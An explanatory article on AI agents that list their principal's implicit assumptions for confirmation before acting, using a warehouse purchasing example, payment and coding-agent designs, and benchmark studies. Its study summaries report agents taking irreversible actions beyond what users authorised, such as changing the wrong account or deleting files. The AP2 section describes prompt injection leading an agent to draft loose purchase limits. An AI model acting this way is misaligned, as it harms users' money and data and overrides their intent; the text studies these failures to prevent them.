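# AI agents that draft their principal's assumptions for confirmation before taking on a task

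## What does it mean for an agent to draft its principal's assumptions?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's purchasing account. It works on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that grants it the authority to act. People usually hand over tasks in a sentence or two, which leaves out most of what they take for granted. Before starting, the agent can list what it believes the principal is assuming and ask the principal to confirm, correct or reject each item.

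Theorists of delegation describe the handover in terms of authority. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a principal transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, and keeps whatever authority the mandate records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that responsibility, accountability and "clarity of intent" must also pass between the two parties. The agent may act on the task once the principal grants it authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines delegation in a form that access-control software can enforce. It distinguishes full delegation from scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources, and from conditional delegation, which the agent may use only while stated conditions hold.

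A warehouse manager might ask an agent to keep packing material in stock through the holiday season and let it spend up to $40,000 without further approval. This is a scoped grant, because the agent may buy boxes and tape but not hire staff. The manager has not made the agent's authority depend on how the season turns out.

### Assumptions, instructions and steps in a plan

An assumption is something the principal believes, about the situation or their own aims, that the grant of authority depends on. For example, a manager might authorize an agent to spend up to a certain sum on purchasing, assuming that orders won't double. If she had expected them to double, she would have set a different sum or kept the purchasing to herself.

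The idea is older than AI agents. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true, because people can argue for hours over whether a claim is a fact or a judgement, and the plan rests on it either way. The method counts an assumption as important if its negation would significantly change the plan. An assumption about the effectiveness of the Army's long-range weapons met this test, but "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" did not, because the Army would operate in much the same way alone.

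"Demand will rise by at most 30%" is an assumption. "Spend at most $40,000" is an instruction, and "order 130,000 boxes on 12 October" is a step in a plan. Software engineers can tell these apart by grammatical mood, a method that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in 1997 and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses for students. Domain assumptions are in the indicative mood, which describes the world as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements are in the optative mood, which describes the world as someone would like it to be because of the machine. A specification is also optative, but a machine can implement it directly.

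The agent can obey or break the spending limit, but its actions don't affect whether the demand assumption is true. The plan step, ordering 130,000 boxes, depends on both, and it keeps the warehouse in stock only if demand stays within the assumed 30%.

Assumptions about the principal's own aims are harder to distinguish from instructions. "The manager will accept prices 15% above last year's" is indicative because it describes a fact about her, but once she confirms it, the agent will treat it much like an instruction.

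A candidate assumption is the agent's written guess at an assumption, put to the principal before authority takes effect. For the warehouse, the agent might draft these five:

- Demand will rise by at most 30% over last season.
- The present box supplier will stay solvent through January.
- The manager will accept unit prices up to 15% above last year's.
- The warehouse has room for a full season's packing material.
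- The company's packaging will stay unchanged until the season ends.

Suppose the packaging item is wrong and nobody wrote it down. In August the marketing department told the manager that a smaller box would replace the current one on 1 December, but she did not think of it when she typed her request. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions like this, which leaders had "forgotten" they were making. The agent finds that the warehouse used 100,000 boxes last season, adds 30%, and in October buys 130,000 at 28 cents each, for $36,400. On 1 December half of the boxes, worth $18,200, are still on the shelves and no longer fit the product. The remaining $3,600 buys fewer than 13,000 of the 65,000 new boxes the warehouse needs, even at the old price.

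The agent has broken no instruction. It bought packing material, stayed under the limit and didn't ask for approval because the manager had told it not to. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes an authority violation, where an agent acts outside its mandate, from agency loss, where it chooses a permitted behaviour other than the one that best fits the mandate. A spending limit guards against authority violations but does very little to prevent agency loss.

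### The order of the steps

After receiving the manager's request, the agent reads what it can, such as last season's orders and the supplier's price list, and works out a tentative plan, but buys nothing. It drafts candidate assumptions from the request and the plan and shows them to the manager, who answers each one. The agent then revises the list, changes any part of the plan that an answer invalidates, and shows her anything the revision added. She grants the agent authority to act only after these steps.

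*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption in computer code as a proposition that the request does not state, that the code treats as true, and that has an alternative which would also satisfy the request but produce meaningfully different code. This definition carries over fairly well to the list an agent drafts for its principal. In a benchmark of 180 programming tasks, Wu counted between two and five such assumptions per task, with an average of 3.8. However, these are choices the model made, and the person who asked may have no view on them. A candidate assumption also attributes its content to the principal, so it can be wrong about her as well as about the world.

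Wu's tool shows its list together with the finished code. In the paper's illustration, a developer confirms four assumptions and changes the fifth, replacing a weak method of scrambling passwords with a stronger one, and the tool rewrites only the affected code. Wu argues for this timing because questions asked before the work begins are about what might matter, whereas a list drawn from finished work shows what the model decided. This good argument is the reason for the tentative plan. An agent that has already made its decisions on paper can list them before acting on any of them, although it then also has a plan to defend and may slant the list. Listing decisions before acting matters more with 65,000 boxes, which may be impossible to send back, than with a few lines of code, which are easy to regenerate.

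Some evidence suggests that checking assumptions late leads to more failures, even in software. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of dependent requests. It found that work resting on a broken assumption failed the next request far more often, while work repaired in time was as reliable as work that had never been wrong. People also tend to check late unless something prompts them. In the formative study behind *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants noticed and questioned an agent's implicit decisions only after the agent had carried them out.

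The rule need not be absolute. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) would let an agent act if, for each claim behind the action, the agent sees that the claim is true, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. An order that the supplier will cancel free of charge for 48 hours meets the last condition, but most of the manager's $40,000 does not.

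The order also determines what happens if she doesn't reply. An agent that sends the list before the grant has nothing to spend until she answers, whereas one that already has the grant can keep buying without her reply.

### Four answers

The manager confirms the storage item because she measured the racks last week. She corrects the price item from 15% to 5%. She rejects the packaging item as false because reading it reminded her of the August meeting. She says only that she had never considered whether the supplier was solvent.

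If the manager corrects an assumption, the agent can revise it at once, but if she only rejects it, the agent has to ask an open question that doesn't suggest an answer. For example, when she rejects the packaging assumption, the agent learns that the packaging will change, but still has to ask when and to what. A confirmation is evidence only of what the manager believes. If she confirms the demand assumption and orders then rise by 60%, the agent correctly guessed what she expected for the season, but the expectation was wrong.

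"I had not considered this" is the least familiar of the four answers, and the philosophy of language has the clearest account of it. De Jager (2009), in *Now that you mention it, I wonder*, separates beliefs that a person holds on evidence from assumptions that a person holds only through not attending to the alternatives. His example is a man called Walt who has lost his keys. Walt has searched his pockets, the nail behind the door and the space beside the phone. A friend asks whether he left them in the car, and he runs out to look. Had she asked about his pockets, he would have said that he had already checked. (The keys turn up in the dishwasher; the question did its work without being right.)

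De Jager puts this in terms of possible worlds, the complete ways things might be. A belief state is the set of worlds that a person has not excluded. Walt excludes the worlds with the keys in his pocket because he looked there, and the worlds with the keys in the car because he never thought of them. Learning a fact ordinarily removes worlds from the set, but the friend's question only adds them. Walt had no evidence for the assumption, so he drops it at once. *Now That You Mention It*, a related chapter, defines a formal update for "becoming aware".

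The manager is in Walt's position when she reads that the supplier will stay solvent. A minute earlier she was relying on this assumption, in the sense that she would have approved a large prepaid order without hesitation. Now she wonders whether it will, so reading the item has changed the state of mind that the agent was trying to record.

A form with only "yes" and "no" gives her no way to report that. "No" would be wrong, because she has no reason to expect a bankruptcy. "Yes" is closer, but once she has ticked it, nobody can tell that answer apart from the one about storage, which is based on a measurement. The agent needs to know the difference because it can rely on the storage answer, but on solvency it ought to look up the supplier's accounts, split the order between two firms or avoid paying in advance. The manager may want to see which it would do before she grants anything. The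 difference also matters if the supplier fails and someone asks what she foresaw.

### The alternatives

The manager could write the list herself, in her own words, but she would have to think of the very things she takes for granted. Unaided memory was patchy in a related task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and all the accounts together touched on 14 of the 23 categories in the paper's taxonomy. When the participants then read short scenarios, every category was familiar to at least some of them. Unnoticed assumptions are, if anything, likely to be harder to recall than these past events.

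The agent could instead ask open questions throughout, such as "What do you expect demand to do this season?" *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, says they should clarify goal, context and constraints whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome, partly because users may not realise that their request was ambiguous. Answering these questions takes up the principal's time. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* of an email assistant that asks about tone, length and recipients for every message, long after the user has made these preferences clear.

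*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together do not settle which actions the user wants. An agent that picks one reading without asking is assuming the user's intent. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books a resort far from the meeting venue. Newer models guess less readily when they can check the records. Zhao and colleagues told agents that a search had found a second matching record but showed them only one. Most of 36 earlier agents acted on the record they could see, whereas the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the other and then never acted. This is progress, but it helps only with facts the agent can look up, and the manager's August meeting may not be in any database.

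An agent can also state its assumption and carry on without waiting for confirmation. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, classifies this separately from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing the gap in the request. Waiting matters little for a report, since the reader can send it back, but it matters more for a purchase, where the manager would otherwise read about the boxes only after the agent had paid for them.

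Finally, the manager could approve only a plan. She would read "order 130,000 boxes in October from the present supplier", find it sensible, and sign. To catch the error, she would have to work out what must be true for the order to make sense. Dewar and colleagues found implicit assumptions the hardest kind to identify, even for analysts with access to a plan's documents and developers. The agent may also depart from the plan after she approves it. Departures from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, made up 11.5% of the 6,623 failure instances that Mittal and colleagues extracted from users' posts on Reddit. That figure is a share of complaints, so it is little guide to how often agents depart from approved plans.

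A drafted list saves the principal effort but may influence her answers. The manager reads five sentences instead of writing them, and one covers a risk she would never have written down. But she also reads "30%" before settling on her own figure, and anchoring, the pull of a value or statement seen first on later judgement, may draw her towards it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, also makes her more likely to accept it. Either effect would lower the detection rate, the share of wrong candidate assumptions that the principal corrects or rejects when shown them. Another hazard is slant, a departure from what the principal would have said that favours the agent's plan, whether or not anyone intends it. An agent already considering a bulk order might write "at most 30%" where the manager would have said "perhaps 10%", or leave the packaging off the list.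 Open questions would remove most of the suggestion, but the manager would have to write out the assumptions herself.

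## Where is this already done?

Shopping and coding agents already draft something for their principal to approve before they act. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard Google announced in September 2025, enforces this approval most strictly. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, and released version 0.2, which supports purchases an agent makes while the user is away.

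### The Agent Payments Protocol

Under AP2, a shopping agent talks to the user, finds products and drafts two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the firms that handle the money. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has the agent assemble the contents of both after it has determined what the user wants. How the agent determines this is outside the specification's scope, although the agent makes most of its assumptions about the user at this step.

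AP2's *Agent Authorization* puts the steps in the same order as the warehouse example. The agent writes the contents of a mandate, a "trusted surface" shows them to the user, and the agent receives the mandate only after she has consented. The trusted surface is a screen that must be "non-agentic", meaning that it runs on deterministic code and uses no language model. It can be a digital wallet, a browser or a separate part of the agent's own application. The user typically confirms with a fingerprint or a face scan, and the surface then signs the mandate. In one of the two arrangements AP2 allows, the agent's provider also controls the surface and holds the signing key, but it must prevent the agent from accessing the key.

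The agent still supplies what appears on the screen. In AP2's worked example, a user buys a pet rabbit for $150, and the agent's request contains both the text for the confirmation screen and the contents of the mandates. Unless the surface compares the two, she could sign something that differs from what she read.

If the user never replies, the agent has no signature, and no merchant that follows the rules will sell to it. The merchant must verify a checkout mandate before completing the sale, and the wallet or other service that holds the user's card details must verify a payment mandate before releasing them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shops, also forbids a business that uses the AP2 extension from completing a checkout without a mandate.

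The user can only approve the contents or withhold approval. The published flows have no step for correcting one item and confirming the rest, so a user who objects to one item has to return to the conversation and have the agent draft the contents again.

### Open and closed mandates

If the user is present for the purchase, she signs closed mandates, which apply to one finished shopping cart with a fixed price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs open mandates, which contain constraints the purchase must satisfy and the agent's public cryptographic key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment firms then run code to check the purchase against the constraints.

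Suppose the warehouse manager is about to go on holiday. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for 130,000 boxes of the current size from the present supplier, and an open payment mandate capped at $40,000. She approves both. On 12 October the supplier offers the boxes at 28 cents each, and the agent signs for $36,400. A cart with 131,000 boxes would fail the supplier's check, and an order at 31 cents a box would fail the payment side's check because it would come to $40,300.

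The order for 130,000 boxes of the old size passes every check. Version 0.2 defines ten types of constraint. Two limit the merchants and items, and the other eight cover payment, including the amount, total budget, payment method and permitted dates. All ten are instructions, which the previous section called optative. The $40,000 maximum partly captures the manager's assumption about prices, but she can't use any of the ten to record that she expects demand to rise by at most 30% or the packaging to stay the same.

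Developers can define new types of constraint if they also supply an algorithm for evaluating them. This works for facts a merchant's software can look up, but the supplier's software can't find out what the marketing department told the manager in August. Under AP2, a constraint fails if the software doesn't recognise it, so a constraint about the packaging would have blocked the order even if the packaging had stayed the same.

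The constraint on items also stops the agent from spreading one checkout mandate over several orders, because the designers haven't yet settled how to prevent duplicates. To buy boxes month by month, the agent would need the manager to approve more mandates. One large order takes the least of her attention, so the format slightly favours it, even though monthly orders would have left far fewer obsolete boxes on 1 December.

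Verifiable Intent is a related standard from Mastercard for proving what a user approved. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that it turns intent from an implicit assumption into an explicit record that others can verify. This fairly describes the limits on a purchase, but the beliefs that led the user to choose those limits remain implicit.

AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire after the shortest time in which the agent can complete its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. For tasks that need much longer, such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* advises developers to let users manage their active mandates and to keep notifying them while the agent works alone. A short expiry leaves less time for circumstances to change from what the user assumed, but it doesn't correct an assumption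 that was already wrong when she signed, so the manager's agent would have bought the wrong boxes even if the mandate had expired on 13 October.

### The agent as a potential attacker

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page or in a message. AP2 therefore requires implementers to treat all language models and agents as potential attackers. *Agent Authorization* argues that even without an attacker, a well-behaved agent needs tighter limits than a person would, because its behaviour isn't deterministic.

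Many of the protocol's rules follow from this. Each closed mandate includes a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed cart, so an agent can't swap one cart for another unnoticed. The open mandate specifies the agent's public key, so a thief who steals the mandate can't use it without the matching private key, which isn't in the mandate. The agent may not submit a second order under the same mandate until the merchant or payment firm has rejected the first. If planted text leads the agent to choose a bad product, the constraints still limit the damage.

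However, the agent also writes the constraints. If it has already read the planted text when it starts drafting, it could propose a generous budget or add a dishonest shop to the list of permitted merchants. The signatures would protect that draft just as they would a good one. The only remaining safeguard is the user reading the screen, and the later sections on slant and on safer designs discuss how much the user can catch that way.

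### What happened to "Prompt Playback"

Version 0.1 of the AP2 protocol came closer to confirming an assumption than the later version. It had the user sign an "intent mandate" for purchases made in her absence. The mandate included a "Prompt Playback" field, which gave the agent's understanding of her request in natural language. AP2's *Core Concepts* lists the same field. The merchant received the signed text and used it to decide whether it could fulfil the order.

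AP2's sample of this field contains "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", which reads more like the user's own request than an agent's understanding of it. A real playback would have stated which size the agent believed the user wore, and perhaps what it took "cool" to mean. Still, the field gave agents a place to state such assumptions, and the user signed whatever was in it.

Version 0.2 of AP2 has no such field. Its mandates contain constraints, keys, hashes and dates, and the only plain language left is in labels such as product titles and merchant names. For a purchase in the user's absence, the agent must still tell her in the conversation what it thinks it is supposed to buy, and she must approve this. But she signs only the constraints that the agent derived from that interpretation.

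The most likely reason for the change is that merchants must now verify mandates with deterministic code, which can compare a price with a limit but can't judge whether a pair of shoes is cool. Developers may define new types of mandate, so a company could bring the field back for its own agents.

Merchants can also notice a gap that the agent has missed. In an example from version 0.1 of AP2, a user asks for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for at most $1,000. Three kinds of seat qualify, and the merchant can either insist that the user come back and choose or sell her the cheapest seats that fit. AP2 leaves that decision to the merchant, who has to weigh lost sales against returns. In version 0.2, the merchant can still bring the user back by returning an error, and she then approves the final cart herself. The merchant will do this only if it sees an ambiguity and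 thinks it worth the interruption, so a box supplier with a clear order for 130,000 boxes would have no reason to ask the user.

### Coding agents

*Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a read-only mode for Google's command-line coding agent. In this mode, the agent can search and read the user's files but can write only to its own plans. The agent proposes a strategy, which the user reviews and refines in conversation before switching to a mode that allows edits.

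While plan mode is on, the software withholds the editing tools, so the agent can't start early. But a session starts in plan mode only if the user has chosen that setting, and she can remove the feature altogether. Google also offers a mode in which the agent edits files automatically. Under AP2, the user can't skip her signature in a similar way, because merchants and payment firms check it.

Gemini CLI also has a tool called ask_user, which lets the agent pause its research to ask the user a question. The agent may offer her several options or ask an open question, such as where to find a missing configuration file. Kipruto and colleagues present this as an alternative to guessing what she intends. Offering options is closer to proposing a candidate assumption, because the agent has already decided which answers she sees.

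The same announcement mentions using the read-only tools to "validate assumptions". The agent checks its own assumptions about the code by reading files, which leaves it less to ask. In plan mode it can also read outside sources such as GitHub issues, databases and Google Docs. If someone had written up the manager's August meeting in a shared document, an agent with this access might have found the new box size without asking her.

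In plan mode, Anthropic's Claude Code explores the code without editing it and then shows the user a plan to approve. Its question tool offers a few ready-made answers and lets the user type a different one.

A plan in either tool may mention its assumptions, but the user approves the plan as a whole, so she can miss them, as the warehouse manager would with the bulk order.

With GitHub's Spec Kit, an open-source set of templates and commands, a coding agent writes a specification before it plans or codes anything. In the templates of late 2025, GitHub instructed the agent to fill gaps in the request with informed guesses, record them under a heading for assumptions, and mark no more than three points as needing clarification. The developer can correct or delete the guesses in an ordinary text file.

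Spec Kit doesn't require the developer to review the agent's guesses. She moves to the planning stage by typing the next command, and any guess she skipped carries forward with those she checked. An optional command has the agent ask up to five further questions, often with a recommended answer that she can accept in one word. Spec Kit therefore has candidate assumptions in nearly the sense of the previous section, but it treats the ones she doesn't review as accepted. The file doesn't show later whether she agreed with a guess or never read it.

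### OpenAI's Model Spec

A company can also train its models to check their assumptions, whatever product they run in. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it (OpenAI, 2025). To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask the user questions where that makes sense.

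This advice suits the desktop case well. A wrong guess does little harm if the assistant only renames the files, but whether it should delete them depends heavily on what the user meant. The warehouse agent's bulk order would also warrant a question. But the advice is only to ask questions where they seem useful, which is much less than giving the user a written list they must answer.

Under another rule in the document, an assistant and its user should agree on the scope of the assistant's autonomy before it works on its own for a long time. The scope covers which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and how long it may take. These are limits, like AP2's constraints, so the manager could agree to all of them and still assume that the boxes will stay the same size.

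OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. This rule also relies on the model to recognise that it is making an assumption and decide that the assumption justifies a question, whereas under AP2 a purchase fails without the user's signature. The model won't ask about the assumptions it fails to recognise, which are the ones the user most needs to hear about.

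### Staff officers and auditors

Military staffs were drafting assumptions for their commanders long before AI agents existed. The US military's *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0, 2020) defines an assumption as a supposition about the operational environment that planners treat as true, without positive proof, because they can't continue planning without it. For an agent ordering stock, "demand will rise by at most 30%" would qualify because the agent can't decide how much to order without some such figure, but "the warehouse has room" would not, because someone can measure the racks.

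The staff presents its assumptions when it briefs the commander on its analysis of the mission. The commander can accept them, change them or add others before the staff develops possible courses of action. Nobody carries out the plan until the commander has approved it and issued an order. In the meantime, the staff tries to replace each assumption with a fact and prepares alternatives in case an important one is false. Subordinate headquarters use the assumptions of the headquarters above them in their own planning, but should challenge any that look unrealistic.

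This definition is narrower than RAND's, which also includes assumptions that an organisation doesn't know it is making. A staff can brief only the assumptions it has noticed, so if none of the manager's planners had thought about packaging, they could not have told her about it, however carefully she went through their list.

ISA 210, the international standard on agreeing the terms of an audit, requires an auditor to establish certain preconditions before accepting an engagement. One is that the client's management acknowledges the premise of the audit, which is that management is responsible for preparing the financial statements, for the internal controls behind them, and for giving the auditor access to the relevant information and people. If management refuses, the auditor must turn the work down unless the law requires them to accept it.

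The auditor usually puts these points in an engagement letter, which management signs and returns. Auditors insist on this because it is better to learn of a disagreement before the work begins. An auditor who believes management has handed over every relevant contract will plan different tests from one who suspects some are missing. When an audit recurs every year, the auditor must consider whether circumstances call for new terms and whether to remind the client of the existing ones.

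An engagement letter differs from the agent's list because the standard fixes the premises in advance for every client, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what a particular company has in mind. Management can't correct the premises the way the manager corrected 15% to 5%. It can only agree to them or lose the audit. The premises also concern management's own duties, so management partly makes them true by signing, whereas the manager can't keep a supplier solvent by confirming the agent's assumption that it will be.

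### What the principal confirms

In all these arrangements, the principal or client responds to a text that someone else wrote, and in most of them the writer will also do the work. The arrangements differ much more in what she confirms. In AP2, a user who signs a closed mandate confirms a transaction, while one who signs an open mandate confirms the limits on a future transaction. In Gemini CLI and Claude Code, she confirms a plan and answers whatever questions the agent asks. Under OpenAI's rule on autonomy, she agrees to a set of limits. Only Spec Kit, the military staff and the auditor list assumptions as separate items that she can respond to before the work proceeds.

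The systems with the strongest safeguards against acting too early make assumptions the hardest to see. AP2 requires a signature before a purchase, but its mandates have no place for a belief about demand or packaging. Spec Kit has a heading for such beliefs, but the developer can continue without reviewing them. The warehouse manager could also type "I had not considered this" to a coding agent, but she could not record that answer in AP2's approval step.

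Auditors can state their premises explicitly and refuse a job unless the client agrees to them, because the same few premises suit almost every client. The warehouse agent's five guesses apply to one manager in one season, so no standard-setter could have written them. The agent has to work out which of her many assumptions to list.

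## How does an agent decide which assumptions to put forward?

The warehouse manager makes hundreds of assumptions when she types her request, even about the strength of cardboard. If the agent listed them all, she would stop reading, so it has to find the ones that might matter and then choose the few worth her attention.

Both jobs are easier with a detailed plan. Dewar and colleagues argue that a plan is less likely to reveal the assumptions behind its main trade-offs if it is tentative or was written without having to consider resources. "Buy boxes as needed" commits the agent to almost nothing, whereas "order 130,000 boxes in October for $36,400" depends on a forecast, a price, a box size and enough room on the racks.

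### What must be true for each act to make sense

The agent can take each act in its plan and ask what has to be true for that act to make sense. Linguists call such background claims presuppositions. For example, "cancel my flight" presupposes that the speaker has booked one. A simple test is to suppose that a claim is false and see whether the act is still sensible. For the October order, this produces at least six claims:

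- Last season's total of 100,000 boxes is complete.
- Demand will rise by at most 30%.
- The present box will fit the products until the season ends.
- The racks can hold 130,000 boxes.
- The supplier will deliver the whole order.
- Nobody else at the company has already bought boxes for the season.

The agent then compares each claim with what it has seen. Zhao and colleagues define an agent's evidence as the set of situations that could have produced everything it has observed. A claim is settled if it is true in all of these situations, refuted if it is true in none, and open if it is true in only some. Last season's records may settle the first claim, and this year's purchase orders may settle the last. The claim about the box stays open, because the records would look the same whether or not marketing decided to change it. Zhao and colleagues advise agents to look up whatever a read-only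 tool can settle and to ask the user about the rest.

They also tested whether agents handle presuppositions this way. They wrote 16 tasks around requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, which presupposes that only one reservation fits. Each agent could search, open a record and take one irreversible action, and its instructions stated only its role. The researchers kept the request the same but varied whether one or two records matched it, and how much the search revealed about the second. Agents couldn't get an answer from the user before acting, so they should have held back when two records matched. The table shows how often agents took the action.

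| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, from a tool whose description says it returns only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
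| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The earlier agents usually knew about the second record. Most could report the count correctly when the researchers asked about it separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning before acting anyway. Agents rarely acted in runs where they opened the second record, but they acted in about three-quarters of the runs where they didn't. More reasoning also helped. At low reasoning effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs. At high effort, it opened the record in over 90% and acted in under 5%, yet it still acted nearly every time when only one record existed.

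A stricter instruction worked less well. When told to do only what the user's words authorised, the earlier agents acted on a counted second record 9% of the time, down from 54%. But the instruction also made them more hesitant in general, and they acted less often when there was only one record.

Even the newest models acted without asking when the search results contained no sign of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is in one sense unavoidable, because an agent that can read exactly the same things in two situations will act equally often in both until it asks. Suppose the company's catalogue has two entries called "standard shipping box", one for the current size and one for the size that starts in December. If a search returns only the first, the agent has no reason to suspect that it needs to ask which box is meant.

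In a second set of tasks, the user stated a claim outright. A user asks an agent to delete a folder and says that it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Of 31 earlier agents, 27 reliably carried out the request when such claims were true. When a count contradicted the user, these 27 carried it out in 28% of runs. When the user made the same request without saying that the folder was empty, they did so in 67%, although the count was the same. Stating the claim led the agents to check it, so writing down an assumption may help an agent even before the principal reads it, although in these tasks the user wrote the claim, not the agent. The newest models never acted on a false claim of this kind.

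However, adding "there is only one" to the reservation tasks backfired. Among the 18 agents that acted reliably on a single record, the sentence raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the count showed two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents checked claims about the record they were about to change, but accepted claims about any other record without checking.

Agents made the same mistake in simulated customer service. The researchers gave customers in a retail benchmark a namesake with the same zip code. When the lookup tool returned the namesake first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A lookup that withheld every account until the user gave a matching street address eliminated the errors, and agents completed about as many tasks as they had without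 the namesake. Some assumptions therefore don't need to go to the principal, because a better tool can check them.

### Where readings of the request lead to different acts

An agent that looks only at what its chosen plan presupposes may miss that the request could have meant something else. It can find assumptions about the request's meaning by writing several interpretations of the request, drafting a plan for each, and comparing the plans.

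The manager asked the agent to keep packing material in stock "through the holiday season". The season might end on 24 December, or it might include January, when the warehouse repacks returned goods and needs perhaps 10,000 more boxes. "In stock" might mean buying everything early so that the shelves are never empty, or keeping the usual two weeks' supply. These readings lead to different orders, so each can become a candidate assumption, such as "the season ends on 24 December". Tape might count as packing material or as office supplies, but the agent can drop that question if it would buy the same tape either way.

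Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. She means driving from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the agent gives her the flight time from Italy to France. They propose that the agent either ask which cities and means of transport she means, or state all its assumptions with the answer. A coding agent can also turn each possible interpretation of a request into a test that the developer accepts or rejects.

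Models often skip this comparison. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models tend to commit to one reading of an unclear question and answer it confidently. When only prompted to seek clarification, the models either did so on every question or asked so vaguely that the reply didn't supply the missing information. The researchers then trained a model by rewarding its questions according to how much the user's reply raised a second, fixed model's probability of giving the correct answer. Vague questions earned little reward because the replies hardly changed that probability. Calculating the reward requires knowing the correct answer, so a developer can use it in training, but the warehouse agent can't calculate it on the job.

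### Goals the principal did not state

Some assumptions concern aims that the manager didn't think to mention. The agent can look for these in her past behaviour. Suppose in each of the last three years she ordered boxes monthly and never more than 40,000 at a time. The agent's bulk order would break this pattern, so it asks what aim could explain the old orders. She may have wanted to avoid paying for stock months before she needed it. The agent therefore drafts a candidate assumption: "The manager is willing to pay for the whole season's boxes in October." She may reject it, or she may explain that the old supplier could never make more than 40,000 a month. The agent can't tell from the pattern alone which answer she will give, so it shouldn't treat the aim as settled.

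*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guesses users' unstated needs from context. In its worked example, a user asks where a colleague, Lin Wei, is. The literal answer is the café, but the system guesses that the user may want to know whether she is free to talk. It rates the gap between the literal question and the probable need at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows it three lookups. It learns that she is busy after two and stops. Across 100 such questions, the system's coverage of unstated needs was only 0.07 higher than that of an agent that could look things up but didn't first infer a need. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so newer ones may do better.

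An agent can also draw on how its principal expects the work to go. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it immediately empties her current account and triggers overdraft fees. If the chatbot had known what she expected, it could have worked out the aims she left unsaid.

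They tested this idea on artificial planning problems. They gave each model the stated goals of a person with some false beliefs, along with the plan that person expected, and the model had to infer the person's unstated goals. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem, and Gemma-4-26B found between 30% and 49%. Qwen found every hidden goal without adding any others in only 15% to 56% of problems, and Gemma in 8% to 32%. These are small models that researchers can run themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

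None of the models asked a question unprompted. When the researchers told them to ask, another language model answered in the person's place, sometimes incorrectly. The replies helped Gemma find more hidden goals on all five types of problem, and on one type its share doubled from 33% to 66%. Qwen found fewer than before on four of the five. Both models also invented goals more often, with the share of their answers containing at least one false goal rising from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An invented goal does less harm as a candidate assumption than as part of a plan, because the manager can reject it, but reviewing each one takes up her time.

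### How often agents notice that something is missing

An agent will use these methods only if it suspects a gap or always looks for one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several benchmarks of the ability to notice gaps. In one, ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem worsened as conversations got longer. In another, agents tended to make up missing details rather than ask for them.

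Agents also ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models, all since superseded, in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively, by which point the warehouse agent might have bought the boxes.

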